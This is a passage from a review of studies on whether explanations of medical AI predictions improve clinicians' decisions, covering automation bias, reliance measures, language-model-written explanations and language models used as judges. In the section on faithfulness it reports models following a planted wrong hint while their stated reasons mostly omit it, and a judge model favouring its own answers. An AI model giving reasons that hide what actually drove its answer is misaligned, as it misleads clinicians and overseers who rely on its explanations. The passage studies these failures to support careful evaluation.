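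In an invented example, night doctors decide whether to call intensive care for 100 past patients, and senior doctors have already settled the right decision for each. The ward model's advice is right for 80 patients and wrong for 20.

| Right decisions | Alone | With the prediction | With the chart as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right (80 patients) | 60 | 68 | 74 |
| Advice wrong (20 patients) | 12 | 9 | 6 |
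| All 100 patients | 72 | 77 | 80 |

The chart raises accuracy from 77% to 80%, but it also raises the number of errors from 11 to 14 in cases where the AI's advice is wrong. A report that gave only the average accuracy would not show this increase.

The chart's value depends on how often the model is wrong. Compared with showing the prediction alone, adding the chart raises doctors' accuracy by 7.5 percentage points when the advice is right and lowers it by 15 when the advice is wrong, so it improves accuracy overall only if less than a third of the advice is wrong. At a hospital where half the advice is wrong, doctors would be right 61% of the time with the prediction and chart, 65% with only the prediction, and 67.5% with neither. The kind of error matters too, because missing a deterioration is usually worse than making an unnecessary call.

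Two rates measure reliance more directly. The first is how often doctors who start with a wrong answer switch to the right one when the model advises it. If no doctor in the example abandoned a right answer that the model supported, this rate rises from 8 in 20 with the prediction to 14 in 20 with the chart. The second is how often doctors who start with a right answer keep it when the model's advice is wrong. If no doctor corrected a wrong answer that the model supported, this rate falls from 9 in 12 with the prediction to 6 in 12 with the chart.

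*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with a language model's help. When the model's answer came with a supporting citation, physicians adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% without one. But they also resisted wrong advice less often, 35% of the time compared with 92%. A citation doesn't explain how the model reached its answer, and answers with and without citations may have differed in other ways. Still, the citations seem to have made physicians more willing to follow the model whether or not it was right.

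Bergomi and colleagues use "white box paradox" to mean the risk that a persuasive explanation of wrong advice creates unwarranted trust. Their figure of 86% acceptance can't confirm this risk.

### Deliberately biased models

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) deliberately put errors into the AI's advice. They recruited 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 American states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be a cause.

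Each participant diagnosed two patients without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%, and six with AI predictions. Three predictions came from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had systematically biased. About half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw image-based explanations. The table shows the change in accuracy from baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

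| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased predictions lowered accuracy, and the explanations did not clearly restore it. Adding explanations recovered 2.3 points (interval −2.7 to 7.2), and even the top of that interval is less than two thirds of the loss. But the table also gives no sign that explanations made people follow the biased model more, and with the standard model, accuracy was 1.5 points higher when explanations were shown.

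The explanations had exposed the model's fault. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they explicitly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The participants may not have recognised what the highlighting meant, since a doctor cannot tell from a coloured patch over a bone that the model is using bone density. The Münster physicians who inspected risk functions had four hours and a list of problems to look for. A clinician diagnosing a patient has neither, so hospitals should not rely on clinicians to find a model's faults while they work.

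### Ten clinicians and 65 scans

Nicolson and colleagues ran the full three-stage design. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar in the UK estimated fetal age from ultrasound images of the head, with 65 images at each stage and at least a day between stages. At the second stage they saw the model's estimate. At the third they also saw its explanation, which matched parts of the image to parts of training images from fetuses of known age.

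An age in days is rarely simply right or wrong, so the researchers compared the model's error with the clinician's first error. They counted reliance as appropriate if the clinician moved towards a model that was closer to the truth, or did not move towards one that was further away. They also measured how far each clinician moved:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

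Suppose a clinician estimates 200 days, the model estimates 180, and the clinician settles on 190. The weight of advice is 10 / 20 = 0.5. If the true age is 184 days, the model was closer and the reliance was appropriate. If it is 198, the clinician over-relied. This can seem odd because the definition classifies the clinician's behaviour, not the result. If the true age is 191, the model was off by 11 days and the clinician's initial estimate by 9, so the move counts as over-reliance even though it cut the clinician's error to one day.

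The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days when they worked alone to 15.7 with the prediction and 14.3 with the explanation. The first improvement was clear, but the second could easily have been chance. Appropriate reliance rose from 65.8% to 69.2%, which was not a clear change either. The clinicians became slightly more confident in their estimates at both steps. Over the study, their willingness to use such software in practice fell from 4.3 to 3.5 on a five-point scale.

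The averages hid large differences between clinicians. Explanations reduced the error of six clinicians by up to 7.1 days and increased that of the other four by up to 4.6 days. One of the six agreed with the model on 49% of images without explanations and 98% with them. For one of the four, agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and this clinician wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". The model's average error was only 9.4 days, so ignoring it was usually a mistake. This clinician probably relied on the model too little, which a study that tested only for automation bias would have missed.

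Clinicians who found the explanations helpful tended to be those who improved, unlike in the prescribing experiment. However, nothing the researchers knew about the clinicians before the last stage, including their age and experience, predicted who would benefit. With ten people, only a very strong pattern would have shown up. The task was also unfamiliar, because sonographers normally measure the head instead of judging gestational age by eye.

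### Boxes or examples on a chest X-ray

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment as evidence that the format of an explanation matters. In that experiment, 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice they believed came from an AI system. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. Three radiologists helped prepare the materials. Part of the experiment compared two explanation formats. Some physicians saw a box around the important region of the X-ray, and others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis for comparison.

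| | Box | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The difference was clear when the advice was right but not when it was wrong, partly because each physician saw only two cases with wrong advice. With the box, physicians also agreed with the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers think this quick agreement may explain the gain in accuracy, and they warn that it could make errors worse when the model fails.

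The two groups hardly differed in how useful they found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnoses. A panel asked to rate the two formats might therefore have rated them equally, although one format led to accuracy 7.5 points higher when the advice was correct. Both groups received explanations, so the experiment can't show whether either format was better than a prediction alone.

### The UK regulator's working group

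The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency convened a group of clinicians, regulators and data scientists to examine explanations of models that predict heart attacks. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) reports on the group's four workshops and a pilot study with eight other clinicians.

In the workshops, regulators were most interested in global explanations. Before using the software, clinicians wanted a short briefing on what the model relies on. They found LIME charts slow to interpret, although the data scientists thought them simple. One chart explained a wrong prediction that the model had made with 97% confidence. The reasons listed in the chart, including age over 75 and earlier heart and kidney disease, were clinically valid.

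The pilot used ten synthetic patient records, five of people at high risk and five of people at low risk. The clinicians judged each record alone, then saw a neural network's diagnosis, its confidence and a LIME explanation. Unaided, most clinicians correctly rated all five high-risk patients as high risk, but also wrongly rated four of the five low-risk patients as high risk. The network was right about eight of the ten patients.

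The majority of clinicians disagreed with the network about six patients and switched to its answer for five of them. Most of these switches corrected a false alarm. In one, clinicians abandoned a correct high-risk diagnosis, which the regulators interpreted as a sign of automation bias or poorly calibrated trust. The majority verdict appears to have improved from six correct out of ten to nine, but clinicians missed one high-risk patient they had originally identified.

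Alattal and colleagues report that trust and accuracy increased with local explanations. However, clinicians saw the predictions and explanations together, so the predictions alone may explain the increase in accuracy. Only two predictions were wrong, too few to estimate how often clinicians would follow a wrong one. The pilot is more useful as preparation for a larger study and for the reaction of regulators, who treated a single harmful change of mind as a safety concern even though the overall result was favourable.

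### Where explanations helped

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports one of the better results. The 76 dermatologists were 79.9% accurate with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% accurate when they also had explanations, a statistically significant gain. With explanations, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that predictions raised clinicians' accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%, but that adding explanations brought no clear further improvement.

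*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* describes an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looking for lung lesions on X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heatmaps than with the black-box model alone. According to the essay, the heatmaps also made users better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. The essay argues from these results that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's reasoning exactly.

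Other gains are smaller or harder to interpret. Ud Din and colleagues rate a study of 35 neurosurgeons among the more reliable. The neurosurgeons' accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with predictions and 88.5% with heatmaps added, but the gain from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a gain, but acknowledges that all the advice in the study was correct. Anything that persuaded participants to agree with the advice would therefore have raised their accuracy.

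*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found 13 studies of how explanations affect performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. A small study can easily miss a real gain of two or three points, so these results don't show that explanations fail more often than they work, but hospitals have no good reason to assume a benefit.

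Greater trust or confidence is not a benefit in itself. Rosenbacke's review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, covered ten studies, all with at least a moderate risk of bias. Five found that explanations increased trust, three found no effect, and two found that explanations could increase or decrease it. The 2026 review mentions studies in which explanations of wrong advice lowered trust, and rightly describes this as desirable. More confidence helps a doctor who is right, but it may stop one who is wrong from asking for a second opinion. The insulin study, *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, therefore scores changes in accuracy and confidence together.

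### Why the results differ

An explanation that only makes people agree with a model more often will seem helpful when the model is usually right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found this pattern. Adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but their effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ between right and wrong advice. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them. Nicolson and colleagues mention a study of antidepressant choice in which explanations of wrong predictions made clinicians' decisions worse.

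*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* summarises research by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experts did not benefit significantly. Explanations may also harm less experienced people more. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on skin disease in which explanations increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced physicians coped better with wrong advice. These findings are compatible because someone who knows little about a task is less able to contradict the model, whether it is right or wrong. A team that tests its explanations on specialists can't assume the same result for junior doctors working at night.

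Explanations in a familiar format are not always safer. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a news report on a 2026 experiment, reports that radiologists did best when a language model set out its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses, which is how doctors often present a case, made them more likely to follow the model's wrong suggestions. In the Oxford study, no participant had used heatmaps to analyse images before, and several found the explanations confusing.

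**Time pressure.** *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, links over-reliance to hurried decisions and to explanations that users found highly reassuring. Most experiments on stored cases don't include time pressure. A doctor answering an online questionnaire at home can study a chart for as long as necessary. The ward model's developers might therefore give each doctor two minutes per case and interrupt some of them with a phone call.

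Participants in the Oxford study received written instructions and videos, and those in the UK pilot had a brief overview of how to read the explanations. Neither team compared trained with untrained clinicians, so the training's effect is unknown. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that training, or explanations closer to how clinicians reason, might make responses more uniform. A team could test the effect of training by teaching a random half of its doctors what a SHAP value means and showing them several cases where the model was wrong.

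### A trial on ordinary wards

An experiment on stored cases measures decisions, but a better decision helps the patient only if someone carries it out in time. Kim and colleagues are running a Korean trial, VITAL-MD, that measures patient outcomes. Its software estimates the risk of cardiac arrest within 24 hours from heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and temperature, and raises an alert when the risk passes a threshold. The rapid response team then reviews the patient but is not required to take any particular action.

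In this stepped-wedge trial, all four hospitals began with usual care and switched to the software one at a time, in random order, over the year to March 2026. The researchers can compare each hospital with itself before the switch and with hospitals that had not yet switched, which helps separate the software's effect from seasonal effects. They leave out a week around each switch.

The main outcome is cardiac arrest among patients whose score passes the threshold at least once. The software also calculates scores during usual care but hides them from staff, so the researchers can identify the same kind of patient in both periods. They planned for about 7,000 such patients among 73,000 admissions, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in cardiac arrests from 6.7% to 4.0%. That would be a large effect, and the trial could miss a smaller one.

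A possible weakness of the comparison is that nurses may take observations more often once the software is introduced. Because the software updates a score with each new set of observations, more mildly ill patients may then pass the threshold. This would lower the rate of cardiac arrest in the group even if no arrests were prevented. The planned analysis of all ward patients should help to detect this.

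Kim and colleagues will also record what staff do after an alert, including how soon they consult critical care, change antibiotics or move the patient to intensive care. These records could show where a benefit comes from, or why there is none. For example, if alerts led to no earlier action, more staff would be a more obvious remedy than a better chart of the risk. The records can't prove that a particular action saved patients, because staff choose which patients to treat, and those patients differ from the rest.

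The trial can't show whether explanations help, because no group receives the same alerts with an explanation added. Hospitals switch from usual care to a package of a score, alerts and staff education. Kim and colleagues say that this design isolates the effect of the software, but that is doubtful because the education is introduced with it. If cardiac arrests fall, the result would show that patients can benefit from a model without a chart explaining each prediction, but adding a chart might still help.

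To find out what explanations add, researchers would have to assign some wards to alerts alone and others to alerts with explanations. Suppose alerts alone bring the rate of cardiac arrest to 4.0% and explanations reduce it further to 3.6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the trial would need about 36,000 high-risk patients in each group, and more after accounting for differences between wards. A more practical outcome would be whether a doctor reaches the bedside within 30 minutes of an alarm. Detecting a rise from 60% to 65% would take about 1,500 alarms in each group. The researchers would have to report true and false alarms separately, because explanations that made doctors more likely to respond quickly to every alarm would not have helped them tell true alarms from false ones.

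## Reviewing explanations written by language models

Most explanations in these experiments were charts, highlighted images or examples. Large language models, which learn from text and can write about almost any patient, can write explanations in prose instead. People need no special training to read prose, but it is harder to review because one sentence can mix facts about the patient, medical claims and statements about a model.

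### Three kinds of text

The examples in this table are invented.

| What the text does | Example | What it has to be faithful to |
|---|---|---|
| Rewords another model's attributions | "The risk is 34%, mostly because of fast breathing" | The attribution chart, which must itself be true of the ward model |
| Gives reasons for the language model's own answer | "Call intensive care, because the lactate is raised" | Whatever led the language model to that answer |
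| Cites sources | "A national guideline advises urgent review at this respiratory rate" | The guideline, and the language model's actual use of it |

When a language model puts an attribution into words, the text may distort a correct attribution or accurately repeat an incorrect one. The model may also add medical claims of its own. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write short explanations of predictions about intensive care patients. One explanation stated that a patient's white cell counts "reflect a severe stress or septic response". That interpretation may be correct, but the attribution method supplied only measurements and importance scores. Claude had also received the patient's full table of values, so a reader can't tell whether the attributions had highlighted the white cell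 counts.

When an explanation cites sources, a reviewer has to check that each one exists, supports the sentence that cites it and applies to the patient. Even a real, relevant source may not have influenced the model's answer.

Reviewers can easily rate a language model's explanation without checking its sources. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 American physicians compared answers from Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool whose maker supplied the questions and sent out the surveys. About two thirds of the physicians saw the answers without citations. They still rated source quality, the criterion on which OpenEvidence had its largest lead, though they can only have judged the sources from what the answers said about them. The results were similar when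 citations were visible, but the median time per comparison was about two minutes, too short to read many sources. Physicians who rated the same pair of answers barely agreed on which was easier to verify (weighted kappa 0.09).

### Do the stated reasons drive the answer?

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. Each model gave up to five reasons for its answer and tied each one to a phrase in the question. The researchers then blanked out one phrase at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

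This result is weaker evidence of false reasons than it looks because a removal test, like the deletion test for charts, can miss a real reason when another is enough by itself. If a patient has both fast breathing and a raised lactate, and a language model would advise calling intensive care for either, removing one leaves the advice unchanged. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing single steps gives only a lower bound on their influence. A reviewer can test the reasons better by removing them together as well as separately.

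Their other experiment is more informative because the researchers introduced the influence themselves. They added a line to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct, and the models chose that option between 74% and 85% of the time. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, while those of GPT-5 and Gemini almost never did. A referral letter that reads "probably a panic attack" might influence a model in the same way, and the model's explanation might list only symptoms.

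Five physicians also rated the same three models' answers to patients' questions, and flagged invented facts in less than 1% of their ratings. This was a different task, but even when an explanation contains no invented facts, a physician reading it cannot see that a hint produced the answer.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) tested six models, most of them small, by removing a clinical concept that the model had cited. The answer changed 23% of the time, less often for correct answers (21%) than for incorrect ones (40%). Bolla and colleagues call this a paradox, but easy questions may simply contain several clues that are each enough to answer them. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 9% of their cited concepts. That measure is harsh, since even one model's cited concepts overlapped by no more than about 14% when it was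 asked repeatedly. Still, a second model's agreement with an answer is no evidence that the first model's reasons are right.

A model's reasoning can also fail to match the patient in the question. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), researchers changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about preventing mountain sickness, but Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, still reasoned about the acute form. Among the models whose reasoning the researchers could read, 73% of such edits changed neither the answer nor the relevant part of the reasoning. Two clinicians reviewed a sample of edits and found that the original answer remained defensible after 98.5% of them. The unchanged answers were therefore mostly acceptable, but the reasoning was faulty because it ignored a changed fact.

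None of these three studies tested a model released in the second half of 2026. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls the faithfulness of reasoning the clearest gap in current evaluation methods. A hospital that wants to rely on the reasons a newer model gives should therefore repeat the removal and hint tests on that model.

### Checking a paragraph claim by claim

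Because readers tend to judge a paragraph as a whole, reviewers should take it apart before they rate it:

1. Split the text into claims that could each be right or wrong on their own.
2. Check each claim against the patient's record, the medical evidence or the output being explained, depending on what the claim is about.
3. List anything important that the text leaves out.
4. Rate relevance and actionability.

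For the second step, reviewers need only three ratings, "correct", "wrong" and "can't tell". *CQA-Eval* (2025), a study of expert ratings of long clinical answers, found that finer distinctions, such as between "agree" and "partially agree", made ratings more variable without adding anything useful.

Suppose a language model rewords the invented patient's SHAP chart like this:

> This patient has a 34% risk of deterioration, driven mainly by a raised lactate. The lactate shows that the tissues are short of oxygen. A respiratory rate of 32 adds to the risk.

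The paragraph contains six claims.

| Claim | Check against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives a 34% risk | Output | Correct |
| Lactate is the main reason | Output | Wrong: respiratory rate has 12 points and lactate 8 |
| The lactate is raised | Record | Correct |
| A raised lactate shows a shortage of oxygen | Medical evidence | Wrong: metformin, among other things, can also raise it |
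| The respiratory rate is 32 | Record | Wrong: the chart shows 26 |
| The respiratory rate adds to the risk | Output | Correct |
| *Left out:* length of stay | Output | It has 4 of the 24 extra points |

Half the claims are correct, but that proportion depends on how the reviewer splits the sentences into claims, so reporting the errors is more useful. Some errors could do more harm than others. A nurse who counts the breaths again will find that the rate is not 32. The claim about oxygen is more dangerous because it could lead a doctor to treat the patient's circulation when the right step is to stop metformin.

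The omission makes the model look more medically sensible than it is. That matters little here, but if the model had given length of stay 20 of the 24 points, as in the variant described earlier, the same omission would have hidden a serious fault that a chart would have shown.

A doctor who rated the paragraph before checking it might well give it the highest score for actionability, since it names a cause and seems to point to a treatment. After checking it, the doctor would have grounds only to recount the breaths and look for the cause of the raised lactate. Anyone with the record and the chart can verify five of the six claims without medical expertise, so only the claim about oxygen needs a specialist.

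When a language model gives reasons for its own answer, reviewers have no chart to compare them with, so they have to change the record and run the model again to check the reasons against the output.

### Four specialists and 50 patients

Yeo and colleagues compared two sources of material for written explanations of models that predicted whether intensive care patients would die in hospital. The models used 48 hours of measurements. Integrated Gradients, an established attribution method, supplied the 75 most important measurements. The researchers' own method, which finds patterns that recur across patients, supplied five patterns with labels such as "Progressive AKI" (worsening acute kidney injury). Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned each method's output into an explanation of under 150 words.

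Four hospital specialists, each with at least ten years' experience, compared the two texts for 50 patients, half of them at high predicted risk. The order was random. Without knowing which method produced each text, the specialists chose the one that better identified clinical concepts and the one more useful for deciding what to do next. After locking those answers, they saw the source material and chose the text that represented its source more faithfully. This last comparison tests only whether the text matches the attributions or patterns, not whether those accurately describe the model. GPT-4o judged the same pairs.

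| | Clinical concepts | Actionability | Faithfulness to the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists' majority (new method / Integrated Gradients / tie) | 39 / 4 / 7 | 23 / 9 / 18 | 4 / 4 / 42 |
| GPT-4o (same order) | 33 / 15 / 2 | 32 / 18 / 0 | 15 / 11 / 24 |
| Agreement among specialists (Fleiss's kappa) | 0.04 | 0.18 | −0.06 |
| Average agreement between a specialist and GPT-4o (Cohen's kappa) | −0.03 | −0.01 | 0.08 |

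A majority of the specialists preferred the new method on concepts and actionability, as did GPT-4o. The specialists had no overall preference on faithfulness. However, they hardly agreed with one another, or with GPT-4o, about individual patients.

Reviewers can share an overall preference without agreeing about individual patients, as in the Pavia study. Suppose four doctors each prefer the new method for 35 of 50 patients, but for a random 35. Kappa would be about zero, because the doctors would agree about particular texts no more often than expected by chance. Yet at least three of the four would favour the new method for about 33 patients and the older one for about 4, with 13 ties. Counting majorities would therefore turn a modest preference of 35 to 15 into one of 33 to 4.

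The specialists also used ties very differently. On faithfulness, one called 45 of the 50 pairs a tie and another never did. Yeo and colleagues attribute the low kappa partly to this, and note that when two specialists both chose a side on concepts, they chose the same one 68% of the time. But all four preferred the new method overall. If each had chosen it just as often but for random patients, they would still have agreed about 64% of the time, so the 68% is little evidence that they agreed about particular patients.

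The preference may depend heavily on wording. The question about concepts asked which text better identified groups of measurements that change together, which is what the new method supplies. When the researchers removed the labels from the patterns, GPT-4o's preference for the new method over Integrated Gradients on this question fell from 33–15 to 24–23. When a language model first summarised the Integrated Gradients measurements into concepts for each patient, Integrated Gradients won 39–11. The specialists did not repeat these tests. The researchers warn that the language model can use its medical knowledge to write a fluent explanation from any source.

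### One endocrinologist

A study with a single reviewer can't reveal this kind of disagreement. If Yeo and colleagues had recruited only one of their specialists, the result on actionability could have been 24–5 for the new method or a 22–22 tie, depending on which one they chose.

In *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing*, Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked one senior endocrinologist to judge patients' risk of type 2 diabetes from their last two clinical notes. The endocrinologist then read an explanation that Llama 3.1 8B had written from the same notes, and judged the risk again. The second judgement matched the first in every case. The paper prints four cases.

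| Case | Recorded outcome | Endocrinologist | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No diabetes | High risk | High risk |
| 2 | Diabetes | High risk | High risk |
| 3a | No diabetes | Low risk | High risk |
| 3b | Diabetes | High risk | Low risk |

Chaturvedi and colleagues suggest that the explanations did not exert undue persuasive influence, but four cases are too few to support this. In the first two, the endocrinologist already agreed with the model, so the explanation could have changed the doctor's mind only in the other two. No changes in two cases is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from 0% to 84%. In both of those cases the endocrinologist was right and the model wrong, so the printed cases can't show whether this doctor would also ignore good advice. A senior endocrinologist is also probably among the hardest people to persuade about diabetes risk.

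The comments are more useful than the verdicts because they identify specific errors. In case 3a, the explanation listed high triglycerides, a type of blood fat, as a risk factor but gave a glucose value as evidence. The endocrinologist called this inaccurate and doubted that a decongestant mentioned in the notes mattered. In case 3b, the model had dismissed a body mass index of 55.7, partly because it had not risen much.

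Case 1 shows why the claims need separate checks. The explanation described a body mass index of 33.4 as class 2 obesity, which starts at 35. In a published comment, the endocrinologist supports the conclusion and does not mention the mistake. The recorded outcome may be wrong, since the patient could have been diagnosed after the records ended.

### Language models as judges

Specialists are expensive, so developers increasingly ask a second language model to rate explanations. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used such judges. Among the 13 that reported simple agreement with experts, median agreement was 83%. The figure depends on how agreement is defined. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51%.

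Judges do best on narrow questions with checkable answers. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini and trained annotators agreed on 95% of 3,864 specific items. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) used GPT-5.1 for tasks such as extracting diagnoses from text, and a clinician who checked the results found precision of at least 95%. Li and colleagues report 89% agreement on whether individual statements in hospital summaries were factually supported, but 73% on the more subjective qualities of mental health counselling.

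Overall quality is harder to judge. Feng and colleagues gave GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the same comparisons as the physicians. The models generally agreed with the physicians about the best system but ranked the others differently. Their average correlation with the physicians' rankings was −0.20 for GPT-5.5, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, where −1 is a reversed ranking and 1 an identical one. These figures are rough because, with only four systems to rank, swapping two neighbours changes the correlation by 0.33. GPT-5.5 clearly favoured its own answers, which the physicians had ranked last. Combining the three judges did not help, giving a correlation of −0.07.

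Other results are more favourable. In *Beyond the Individual* (2026), a judge's scores for clinical intake notes correlated with physicians' scores at 0.66 to 0.86 on one dataset. But a judge's scores can correlate highly with physicians' and still always be too generous, which matters if the score decides whether a text is safe to show. Using several judges doesn't remove this risk, since four of them could agree with one another and still be wrong by a human's standard, as *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) points out. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a group of language models matched the main expert panel more closely than a second human panel did. This counts in the judges' favour, but their weighted kappa with the main panel was only 0.22 to 0.44, so they could outperform the second panel without agreeing closely with the main one.

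The comparison by Yeo and colleagues supports using a language model judge to choose between two ways of generating explanations before specialists review them. The support is weak, because the judge matched the specialists' preference on two questions, which would happen by chance one time in four. The comparison does not support letting a judge approve or reject the explanation for a particular patient, since GPT-4o's verdicts on single pairs were almost unrelated to any specialist's. A better judge would not solve this, because when specialists disagree this much, there is no settled expert verdict to reproduce. The team first has to ask the specialists a clearer question.

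Splitting the text into claims gives a judge clearer questions to answer. It could compare the respiratory rate in the invented paragraph with the record, and the order of the reasons with the SHAP chart. A clinician would still need to decide what the lactate means and whether the text helps. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends validating a judge against physicians separately for each criterion, because the best of five judges in an earlier study reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of the eleven criteria.

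That validation should include texts with planted errors. Li and colleagues cite a study in which Claude Opus 4.6 agreed well with human annotators on medical concepts (kappa 0.78), but much less when the researchers had altered the concepts (0.24). A team could change 26 breaths to 32 in some texts, swap the top two reasons in others, and count how many changes the judge catches.
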